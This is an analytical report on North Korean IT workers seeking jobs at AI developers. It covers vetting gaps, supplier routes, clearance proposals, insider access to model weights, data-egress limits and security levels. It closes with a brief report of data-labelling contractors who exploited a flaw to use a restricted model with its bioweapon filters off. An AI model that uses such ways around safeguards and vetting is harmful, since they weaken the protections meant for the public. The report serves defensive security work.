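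Hurried hiring could also have contributed. Okta notes that companies rushing to expand their engineering teams may screen applicants less carefully. This could raise the number of interviews even if the workers applied no more often. If so, a larger share of their applications would lead to interviews at AI companies than at other employers. Okta counted interviews but not applications, so its study can't show whether this happened.

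The workers may also have become better qualified for AI jobs. The Record reports Okta's finding that they use chatbots to learn programming languages and other skills a job requires, and Microsoft says a few employers described them as among their most talented staff. If new skills were the main cause, the workers should also be getting more machine-learning jobs at banks and hospitals, and doing different work once hired. Anthropic's finding that they mostly used Claude for websites, apps and general programming is evidence against this explanation.

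The most worrying explanation is that the North Korean state wants AI secrets. Workers sent to steal them would probably concentrate on a few developers, keep trying after rejections, accept lower pay to get in, and stop looking for other work once they had the right job. The workers in the public studies behave differently. Zorz reports that one persona was finishing onboarding paperwork at one company while pursuing jobs at seven others. The cell that Nisos infiltrated sought wages and avoided cybersecurity jobs. However, a small group sent to steal secrets could easily go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary applications.

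North Korea seems interested in people who work in AI. A 2025 CNN article in the AI Incident Database describes a fake job portal that impersonated Anthropic and other companies to trap job applicants. The head of the team that found it knew of no victims. *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025) describes what appears to be the same portal as an attempt to get hired at AI companies, but the portal targeted genuine applicants. *Fake Recruiters Linked to North Korea Hit 3,100 IPs* (Munene) reports that a similar campaign targeted internet addresses linked to AI, cryptocurrency and finance firms. These cases involve fake recruiters, so we can learn little from them about why the IT workers apply for AI jobs.

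Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, says the workers increasingly seek AI and machine-learning jobs. Kell reports that Schmidt thinks the high salaries and valuable data attract them. Salaries and vacancies are enough to explain what Okta found, and hurried hiring probably contributed.

A worker's motive for applying matters less once he is hired, because he could later pass his access to others. Okta expects North Korea's espionage and ransomware units to see such jobs as a way to gain access.

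### Known attempts and hires

A few North Korean workers are confirmed to have been hired for AI work, none at a frontier developer. The Californian defence contractor that lost controlled files developed AI-powered equipment. KnowBe4's fake employee was going to join its internal AI team, and the employer in Virginia had hired its worker for a military project using generative AI. These companies needed programmers, and nothing public suggests that any of them held a frontier model's weights.

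Other reported attempts are harder to attribute. Candid.Technology's *North Korean IT workers are using deepfakes to get jobs* mentions a Polish AI company that nearly hired a candidate who didn't exist, after two separate deepfake interviews. The case prompted Unit 42 to study the technique, and one of its researchers with no experience made a real-time deepfake in just over an hour, so almost any fraudster could have been behind the Polish attempt.

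Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices and video, interviewed a deepfake applicant called Ivan for a software engineering job on its deepfake detection team, according to GetReal Security's *Meet the deepfake fraudster who applied to work at a deepfake specialist*. He applied again eight days later. The second application is weak evidence that he was assigned to target Pindrop, because people who send applications in bulk also apply to the same company twice.

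Among the largest technology companies, Amazon has said the most about its hiring. The worker it caught by his typing delay was a systems administrator who came through a staffing agency. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reports that Amazon watched him for a few days before dismissing him and that he had no access to relevant data. His laptop was in Christina Chapman's home in Arizona, which agents searched in October 2023, so the case is probably older than the news reports from late 2025 suggest.

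At that time Amazon said it hadn't found any North Koreans among its direct employees. That is a little hard to reconcile with Schmidt's remark, which Kell reports, that the impostors write noticeably worse code in the office than they do remotely. He may have been describing contractors, or repeating what other companies had told him.

Google official Iain Mulholland said at a security conference in 2025 that North Koreans had applied for jobs at Google but that it had hired none so far. CyberScoop's *North Korean operatives have infiltrated hundreds of Fortune 500 companies* (2025) quotes him warning companies that don't see the problem that "it's because you're not detecting it".

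Microsoft (2026), OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic have published a good deal about the workers, but neither they nor Meta seem to have said publicly whether any have applied to or worked for their own companies.

Amazon's administrator is therefore the closest to a confirmed case at a frontier developer. Amazon trains its own AI models, but he came through an agency and nothing links him to those models. No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that a North Korean IT worker was on its own payroll or worked on its models.

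### Why silence is weak evidence

Many companies that have hired these workers keep quiet about it. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told CyberScoop that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired them, and that nearly every security chief he had spoken to about the problem admitted hiring at least one. Companies with a problem are more likely to talk to Mandiant about it, so his sample probably overstates how common these hires are. DTEX found full-time North Korean employees with privileged access at 7 percent of its customers. At that rate, 35 Fortune 500 companies would have one, far fewer than Carmakal's hundreds, though DTEX was counting a narrower group of workers. Even 35 is many more than have come forward. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) says nearly every Fortune 500 company is hiding such a hire.

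A rough calculation shows how little to conclude from silence. Suppose there is a 7 percent chance that a given developer has hired one of these workers. Suppose also that developers discover half of such hires and make one in ten of the discoveries public. The public then hears about only 5 percent of hires, and would hear nothing in the other 95 percent of cases:

chance of a hire, given silence = (0.07 × 0.95) ÷ (0.07 × 0.95 + 0.93) = 6.7%

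Silence barely changes the estimate, and this would be true at any low rate of disclosure. A truthful statement that the company has looked and found nobody is more informative. If every company that had found nobody said so, the same numbers would put the chance at about 3.6 percent, which is the chance that the company missed a hire. Only the 7 percent comes from data, and it describes DTEX's customers, not AI developers.

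A statement like Google's is weaker evidence if the company hasn't looked hard for North Korean workers. Schmidt told Bloomberg that Amazon wouldn't have found its administrator if it hadn't been looking for them, according to heise online.

### The routes through contractors and suppliers

An impostor who can't get a job at an AI developer may still be able to work for one of its suppliers. Rubin warns companies that use contract IT workers that "this has probably happened to you". The table gives the usual arrangements, which vary by contract.

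| Route | Who normally checks identity | Whose systems the worker enters |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing agency | The agency, and sometimes the client | The client's, often on the client's laptop |
| Outsourcing firm | The firm | The firm's, and those of one or more clients |
| Freelance platform | The platform, when someone opens an account | Whatever the client gives the freelancer access to |
| Data-labelling or evaluation supplier | The supplier or its subcontractor | Usually the supplier's |
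| Software vendor | The vendor | The vendor's, though its code may run on the customer's |

An agency worker can have much the same access as an employee. In Amazon's case, the agency believed it had hired someone in Arizona, and Amazon sent him a laptop. Because Amazon owned the laptop, its security software could measure the typing delay, which the agency could not see. The agency may also be part of the fraud, like the front company in McKenzie's investigation or the New Jersey network's shell companies, and the client is then relying on the people behind the fraud to vet the workers.

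Outsourcing firms employ workers themselves and place them with clients. Okta often found North Korean workers interviewing at large outsourcing firms, which hire constantly for remote contract jobs. Many of these firms check backgrounds well, but one mistake can give an impostor access to several clients. Okta advises clients to treat suppliers' staff as possible insider threats and, where they can, to have contracts require identity checks, named accounts and a right to audit.

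North Korean workers often use other people's accounts on freelance platforms, so the person who passed the identity check may not be the one doing the work. Platforms can see some signs of this that a client can't. In a joint alert in July 2026, eleven governments told platforms to look for unnaturally long total working hours and for users who post false reviews of themselves. A start-up that hires a freelancer for a week may give him access to its code without doing any checks of its own.

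AI developers also pay suppliers for workers who label data, rate a model's answers or test a new model for faults. These workers usually work in the supplier's software, where they see their own tasks and perhaps answers from an unreleased model. They normally have no login to the developer's internal systems, though specialist testers may get more access. The work is remote and developers need a lot of it, so it ought to appeal to North Korean teams, although simple rating jobs pay much less than programming. Okta's study discusses outsourcing and freelancing but not data labelling, and there doesn't seem to be a public case of a North Korean worker at such a supplier.

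A software vendor's customer may not know the worker's name. Fortune (2025) describes a web developer who built an election campaign site for an Oregon state politician and left some minor edits to a subcontractor. A known North Korean IT worker then logged in to the site with credentials linked to the developer, who said he knew nothing about the scheme. The campaign said the site held no user data or sensitive details. McKenzie found a longer chain, in which an agency supplied two operatives to a client and they worked on login systems for the client's own customers. Those customers had no contract with the agency and may have had no reason to ask who the operatives were.

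An AI developer that buys software can be in the same position. It can check the vendor's security and test the code, but it has to trust the vendor to know who wrote it.

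## Whether AI developers' vetting would catch them

A frontier AI developer would probably catch a North Korean IT worker whose job required him to be in the office most weeks. It would have a fair chance of catching a fully remote contractor, though perhaps not before he had a login. It might never check a supplier's employee. These judgements rest mostly on the best-documented cases, which occurred at other employers.

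### What developers have made public

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that 11 of the policies it studied cover the security of model weights. Protecting the weights depends partly on whom a company hires, but a company can commit to protecting them without saying whether anyone will meet new contractors in person or examine their passports closely.

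The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* advises firms to run programmes for detecting insider threats, because their own staff can endanger the security of their models. The brief doesn't show how thoroughly any one company follows this advice.

AI developers' actual security practices tend to become public when something goes wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. The criminal complaint that followed refers to camera footage, a room that only some employees could enter, and security staff who opened an unattended bag. OpenAI evidently monitors its offices, but these measures would not affect a remote worker who never comes to one.

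An employer that restricts access by nationality relies on what its staff have told it about themselves. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. To apply such a rule to its staff, an employer has to check its records of their nationality, where a North Korean with a stolen American identity would appear as an American.

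Google has said it had North Korean applicants and hired none of them, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't seem to have said whether they had or hired any.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers disclose a summary of their background checks for high-risk roles and report cases in which employees or contractors broke security rules. The paper treats thorough vetting, strong deterrence and a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety. A low number is hard to interpret, because weak vetting also flags few people. The paper acknowledges that foreign agents are "difficult to catch" even with world-class personnel security.

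Whether a developer would catch a fake worker therefore depends less on its general commitments than on details such as who hands over the laptop and whether that person has seen the interview recording. Outsiders shouldn't assume that all five developers handle these details well, or that any handles them badly.

### Three applicants

Suppose three North Korean IT workers each use a real American's stolen identity, with their own photograph on the driving licence. One applies for an engineering job in an AI developer's office, another applies for a remote contract with the same developer, and the third gets a job with one of its suppliers.

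| Step | Engineer in the office | Remote contractor | Supplier's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video interviews | Probably passes | Probably passes, perhaps with a proxy | The developer may not hold any |
| Background check | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes, if the supplier runs one |
| Getting a laptop | Has to turn up | Exposed only if someone has to meet him | Often uses the supplier's laptop |
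| First months of work | Probably exposed by regular attendance | May be exposed by device records or typing delays | Mostly visible only to the supplier |

The engineer's documents wouldn't expose him, even if someone inspected the licence on his first day. But if he lives in Shenyang, working in person would require him to enter the United States and stay, so he would have to deceive border officers as well as recruiters.

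His team could send an American stand-in instead. Workers already pay people to take drug tests for them, but a stand-in at an AI developer would have to come in week after week and discuss code that someone else had written overnight. At $300 a day for three days a week, the stand-in would cost about $45,000 a year, which a well-paid engineering job could cover. It would be harder to find someone who could convince expert colleagues but wouldn't rather take such a job himself.

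We can be fairly confident that requiring regular office attendance would keep out a worker who only wants a salary, because the same effort would get him several remote jobs. However, Amazon's security chief has said that impostors write worse code in the office than they do remotely, which suggests that some of them, or their stand-ins, do turn up. Exceptions also weaken the rule, since a new hire who starts from home because of a family emergency can keep working remotely until somebody insists that he come in.

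A remote contractor can pass vetting more easily, because a proxy can handle the interview calls and a facilitator can receive the mailed laptop. The developer would probably expose him if it reached the real American behind the identity through contact details he hadn't supplied. It could also ask him to collect the laptop in person from an employee who had seen the interview. A stand-in might still get through that meeting, but only if he had also been the one interviewed.

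If the developer does neither, it has to rely on noticing something after he starts work. Amazon noticed a delay in its administrator's typing, and the military AI contractor in Virginia noticed something on a video call. We hear much less about employers that notice nothing.

A developer that monitors its laptops closely would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a careless worker within weeks or months. There is much less reason to expect it to stop a well-organised team before the first login, especially if an American facilitator lends the team his own name and face.

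OpenAI and Anthropic may have one advantage over other employers, because both have studied suspected North Korean workers who used their chatbots. If privacy rules allow it, they could compare applicants' email addresses and phone numbers with those of accounts they have closed, though this would catch only workers who reuse an address or number.

The developer is least likely to catch a fake worker employed by a supplier. If he works on the supplier's laptop and systems, the developer's recruiters never meet him and its security software doesn't record what he does. A contract can let the developer audit the supplier's identity checks, but the auditor would probably find a clean background report on file.

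It would help more to require the supplier to have someone meet each worker before he gets an account with the developer, and to confirm later that the same person is using it. A worker who has such an account on the developer's own laptop is in nearly the same position as the remote contractor. If he has no account, the developer is protected mainly by his limited access. Confidence is low either way about whether he would be caught, because suppliers vary widely and some check their staff carefully.

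### The case for government-style vetting

The most detailed recent proposal for stricter checks is in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda published in July by staff at the AI security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations. The agenda says the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient. Such checks don't reveal whether someone has money troubles that make them easy to blackmail, or contacts with a foreign intelligence service.

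Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the US government's security clearance process for people who handle model weights, training data and other sensitive material. Clearance investigators look at finances, foreign travel and contacts, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. They take fingerprints and may use a polygraph, and lying to them can be a crime. One version of the proposal would extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles. Another would use selected parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Either way, companies would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

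The agenda's rankings come from a small group. The researchers invited 30 experts to an initial interview and spoke to five, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas at a workshop and scored each project's importance. Seven more experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers counted existing work on each project. They combined the results as follows:

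cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Government-supported background checks scored 0.48 and ranked eleventh. They were included in the published list of priorities only because the team had merged some similar projects and wanted to restore the balance between its two rankings.

The importance scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers converted participants' ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. Background checks averaged 24.2, about half the score of the highest-ranked project, a national strategy to deter the theft of AI. Ten people would produce that average if two gave a 5, four a 4, two a 3 and two a 2. Participants also disagreed about background checks more than about most other projects, and a few very high ratings may account for much of the average.

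The workshop also did not test whether commercial checks fail. That claim comes from the chapter on vetting, which experts wrote from their own knowledge and research. It is still plausible, because many employers have received clean reports on false applicants.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them own part of it. Irregular also helped design the study. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and had them look for bias. The disclosure statement lists recommendations that could bring these companies business, such as audits and security standards. Background checks aren't among them, so the conflict seems a weaker reason to doubt the chapter on vetting than the chapters on auditing.

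The authors admit that excessive restrictions could slow research, put off talented staff and create single points of failure, for example if only one cleared person can repair an important system. Companies would need specialist security officers, and many would have to hire outside firms to help. Governments would have to decide which companies the rules cover and how to enforce them.

### Would a clearance expose an impostor?

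To support their proposal, Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean workers who used stolen identities and a Google engineer who stole trade secrets. A clearance investigation addresses these two problems in different ways.

Much of the investigation is a deeper search of records, so an impostor who had stolen the identity of an American with steady finances and no foreign contacts would look even safer. Fingerprints help only if there are earlier prints to compare them with. The real person may never have given any, and the impostor's prints would then go on file under the stolen name.

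Interviews are more promising. An investigator can show a former neighbour or colleague a photograph of the applicant to check that he is the person in the records. The Security Level 5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting the most sensitive AI systems, requires verified interviews with the employee and his referees at the top two of its five vetting levels. These interviews would probably expose most of the stolen identities that North Korean workers have used, provided the investigator found the referees independently.

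It wouldn't expose a willing accomplice, such as the defence contractor's employee in Virginia who lent out his identity and his top secret clearance.

The SL5 standard describes its vetting as the closest private companies could feasibly get to a government clearance. But it says companies may still need government involvement to protect themselves against the attackers the standard is meant to stop.

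### Employees who use their own names

The Google engineer, Linwei Ding, did not need a false identity. According to the indictment the Justice Department announced in March 2024, he copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. He has since been found guilty. Gekker and colleagues report that he stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and software for training advanced models.

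Identity verification would not have caught Ding, who worked under his real identity. A check on foreign business ties might have helped, but only if Google had run it after those ties began. Monitoring for large transfers of files to personal accounts would have been more direct, and it works just as well on an impostor.

The OpenAI case is less clear, and the accused engineer has pleaded not guilty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint. He had worked at the company since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Prosecutors say that someone had installed it about two days earlier, and that cameras had filmed the engineer on several dates near the room, which he wasn't allowed to use. They also say that security staff later found a similar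 device in a bag with his wallet.

He faces one charge, intercepting spoken communications, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. His lawyer wrote, in a successful request for his release on a $1 million bond, that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) adds that prosecutors objected to any suggestion that their investigation was complete. His trial is due to begin in January 2027.

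He too seems to have had a real career. His LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

Government-style vetting might have found grounds to question him. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege he exchanged frequent messages during 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to return for a job on an AI project. But many foreign engineers probably get job offers from home, and accepting one is legal. A vetting officer who knew about the messages would still have had to guess whether they mattered. Prosecutors say the device was discovered because somebody looked behind the television.

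An impostor and a disloyal employee need different checks before hiring. Meeting an applicant and contacting the real owner of his name can expose an impostor, while questions about money and foreign ties are meant for people using their real identity. After hiring, the two behave more alike, since both have to copy, record or send something. A developer that can make only one improvement would probably gain more from monitoring its sensitive systems than from lengthening its questionnaires.

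### Objections to clearances, and the replies

Clearance investigations often take months, and AI developers compete for staff who can start elsewhere within a week. People waiting for clearance also can't do the parts of existing projects that require it.

Foreign researchers would bear most of the burden. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Another study found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China. If American companies became unwilling to hire foreign researchers, some would presumably work for competitors abroad.

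Excluding foreigners would also do little against North Korean IT workers, who often claim to be American when they apply to American companies. A company that examined only its foreign staff more closely would investigate honest Canadians but skip a North Korean using a stolen American identity.

Privacy is a further objection, since few people want an employer to know about their debts or mental health treatment. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, also regulates investigative reports on applicants by outside firms. The employer must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A witness told a US Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because applicants shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves.

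The main reply to all these objections is to investigate only people whose access could do serious damage. Just Security proposes roughly three tiers:

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities | A review of substantial ties to certain foreign countries |
| The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, clearance-style criteria and continuous vetting |

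The middle tier draws on American arms-export rules, which in some cases let companies consider a person's contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone. These would include regular travel to a country of concern and continuing business there.

Reserving deep vetting for employees with the most sensitive access greatly reduces the number of people affected. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 100 of whom can move the model weights, and deep vetting wrongly blocks 5 percent of honest people. Vetting everyone this way would block about 250 people, while vetting only those 100 would block about five. The wait for vetting to finish would also matter less, since a new employee could do other work in the meantime.

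However, the tiers are better suited to export-control compliance than to catching impostors. A worker posing as an American would easily pass the bottom tier, because the checks there depend on the identity he has stolen. He could then get more access with another forged document, as prosecutors say one North Korean did at a Serbian cryptocurrency company. A developer that uses tiers therefore needs a basic identity check, in person where possible, for everyone who gets an account, and a stronger check when someone moves up a tier.

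The replies on privacy are less satisfying. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined roles. Both would make vetting easier for companies. But an applicant who can't see the report can't correct it, which is a serious problem for someone whose identity a North Korean worker has used at five other companies.

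### What the White House standards may require

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. All five of the developers discussed here are therefore covered, but Amazon, which has said more than most about North Korean applicants, isn't among the six. The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies have since agreed to:

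| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments, as the White House has described them, don't mention checks on staff. 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says the plans will cover areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity. Cybersecurity standards usually cover who can access sensitive systems, so the January standards might require companies to limit or log access to model weights, or to have two people approve certain actions. Vetting might be included as a condition of access, but the companies could just as reasonably leave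 it out because hiring isn't a technical control.

A requirement for a "background check" would add little protection against a stolen identity. Requiring someone to confirm in person the identity of everyone who can access the weights, including suppliers' staff, would be more useful. Even then, the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date in the table before anyone outside it had looked at how it hires.

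In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models, which could include help with personnel vetting. The most valuable help against North Korean IT workers might be for the FBI to compare a developer's new hires with the names, addresses and bank details it has from years of laptop farm cases, which would be much simpler than a security clearance.

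## What a false hire could reach inside an AI developer

A North Korean IT worker hired by an AI developer could probably read internal messages on his first day, and some of them might explain how the company trains its best model. He probably couldn't copy that model's weights.

### The assets at risk

AI developers hold several kinds of secrets, and the number of staff who need each kind varies widely. The table shows a typical pattern, though companies differ.

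| Asset | What it includes | Who usually needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files that make the model work | The servers that run the model, and the few engineers who look after them |
| Training code | Programs that prepare data and train models | Many engineers and researchers, often only for their own part |
| Unpublished methods | Knowledge of what works in training and what has failed | Researchers and the engineers who work with them |
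| Customer data | Contacts, contracts, account records and conversations with the model | Sales and support staff for the records, very few people for the conversations |
| Credentials | Passwords and access keys | Everyone has some, and administrators have the most powerful ones |
| Internal messages | Chat, email and meeting transcripts | Nearly everyone |

New engineers get access to whatever their tasks require. Someone who builds the website where customers chat with a model needs the site's code and a test account. The site sends each question to the servers that run the model and displays the answer, so he could work on it for years without opening the weight files. Judging by what they ask Claude, North Korean workers mostly do this kind of programming. An engineer on the training team works much more directly with the weights, because he edits the training code and starts the jobs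 that produce them.

Contractors usually get less access, but it depends on the job. A data labeller may see only the next answer to rate, while a systems administrator, such as Amazon's false hire, may be able to reset passwords or change other people's permissions.

Credentials are valuable mainly because they give access to other systems. Developers sometimes leave access keys in code by mistake, so a worker who copies code may also get keys to systems that his own account can't reach.

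The assets that are easiest to reach may also be the most useful to a worker who wants money. After being dismissed, the worker could use salaries, customer contracts and embarrassing messages for extortion. Stolen weights are harder to sell, and running a large model takes expensive chips that sanctions make difficult for North Korea to buy. A worker under state orders to steal AI secrets would have different priorities.

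### Between an ordinary account and the weights

Anthropic has published enough about its protections to serve as an example. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A page of updates to its safety policy lists the measures it had in place or planned in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026).

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights. Anthropic planned to sort staff and data into several levels, give each role only the permissions it needs, and build research tools that don't expose the weight files. In the earlier example, 100 of the developer's 5,000 employees can move the weights, so a false hire in a randomly chosen job would have a 1 in 50 chance of being one of them. A new remote software developer's chance is probably lower. This protection can weaken because people tend to collect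 permissions as they change teams, and companies are often slower to remove access than to grant it.

Under two-party authorisation, even an employee with the right role needs a colleague's approval to open the model weights. Anthropic also planned to make such access temporary and to require a stated reason and a physical security key. However, the approver assesses the request but doesn't verify the requester's identity. A colleague who had worked with a false hire for months would have little reason to doubt him.

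The company can also control the laptop. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which should stop a facilitator from installing remote desktop software, as the Nashville facilitator did. A KVM device needs no software on the laptop, so this control wouldn't stop it. Anthropic's plans included a list of approved accessories, which might make an unfamiliar device stand out. But no control on the laptop can stop somebody from photographing the screen.

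Logs record who opened what, and when. They can reveal a website developer who starts reading training code, but a worker who reads only what his job requires will look normal in them. Anthropic also planned to set up fake model weights and monitor who opened them. Honest staff have almost no reason to open the fakes, so this should produce few false alarms, but it catches only people who go looking for weights.

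All these measures still depend on trusting some employees. Participants in the workshop run by Gekker and colleagues gave high importance to two projects that would shift some of that trust to hardware. One would use secure areas of a chip to protect weights while the model is running, and the other would use a tamper-proof module to protect them from theft. The projects ranked fourth and eighth among priorities for future work.

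### One terabyte at one gigabyte a day

Model weights are easier to guard because they are so large. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, and its systems can block the traffic if an unusual volume suggests a theft.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the limit is one gigabyte a day:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 1,000 days

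That is about two years and nine months. Without the limit, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the same files in just over two hours.

The delay helps mainly by giving the company time to notice. Suppose somebody has a 1 percent chance of spotting the leak each day, regardless of what happened on earlier days. The chance that it goes unnoticed for all 1,000 days is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A one-day theft has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed.

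The same limit gives much less protection to smaller files. The sizes here are only examples:

| What leaves | Size | Time at one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days |
| Weights of a small model | 50 gigabytes | 50 days |
| Training code | 500 megabytes | 12 hours |
| A document describing a training method | 100 kilobytes | 9 seconds |

Lowering the daily limit wouldn't solve this. To make the document take 1,000 days, the company would have to allow only 100 bytes a day, roughly one sentence, and nobody could work that way. The limit probably doesn't cover the document anyway, because researchers read and write about their methods on ordinary laptops.

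The limit also protects only the copies of the weights behind it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says researchers' laptops sometimes hold weights too, though this will probably become less common. In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary. It expected to lower them enough over time that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

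### Methods that fit into a conversation

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. The report identifies 44 ways to attack them, in nine categories. A developer can keep its model weights in one well-guarded place, but RAND notes that this knowledge is much harder to contain because it is spread so widely.

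A false hire can also leak information just by viewing it. Most North Korean workers record their screens for their superiors, so one who reads a colleague's notes on a training method passes them on whether or not he means to. The developer's limit on outgoing data does not affect the recording.

The recipient of such notes would still have to write the code, gather the data and pay for the computing to build a working model. North Korea may not have the means to do this at the scale of a frontier developer. The notes might be worth more to a company or government that has the means.

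### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5 in a 2024 report for RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote it, the report identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A developer's level depends on the strongest kind of attacker it could probably stop.

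| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

SL3 is the first security level that covers insiders, but one backed by a government can be much harder to stop. A North Korean worker who wants a salary, and copies files when he gets the chance, is roughly an SL3 threat. If North Korean intelligence used his login for a planned theft, with its own hackers helping from outside, the developer would probably need SL4. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show that it has capable hackers.

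SL5 is probably more than a developer needs against North Korea alone, because it is meant for attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art" (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*). A frontier developer may still need it, because China and Russia could want the same weights.

RAND's 2026 report has a separate five-level scale for the security of training methods, with each level matched to a more capable attacker. A developer could reach SL4 for its weights but a much lower level for its methods, because securing the weight files does little to control what staff write to one another.

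### What Anthropic promises, and what it leaves out

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security measures mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before those protections took effect, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard covers. According to Anthropic, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

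The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the revised text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The security standard still covered criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state hackers who use untargeted methods. Anthropic also promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from insiders without access to the systems that process the weights. The post argues that Anthropic probably wasn't meeting even these remaining commitments.

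A North Korean IT worker is an ordinary employee, whom the standard covered, but he also answers to a state, which put him outside it. Anthropic would presumably still try to stop him, since two-party authorisation applies to everyone who requests access to the weights. The exclusion means only that the company didn't promise to succeed. That may be more honest than making a promise few companies could keep, but the standard didn't cover the insiders a government is most likely to use.

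Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also sets a goal called "eyes on everything", under which Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. This might catch a false hire who strays outside his job, but probably not one who takes only what he sees in the course of it.

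The same policy describes a much stronger standard for models that could replace all of a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Developers of such models would need protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 and would have to ensure that even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, gained little ability to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it can't commit to doing it alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument makes sense for decisions about pausing, but it is less convincing for insider controls, which a company can tighten without waiting for its competitors, though they slow down its staff.

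OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own policies, and their measures and exclusions needn't match Anthropic's.

### Contractors who used a restricted model

A person can misuse a model without copying its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an access key that let them use Anthropic models outside their work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological answers.

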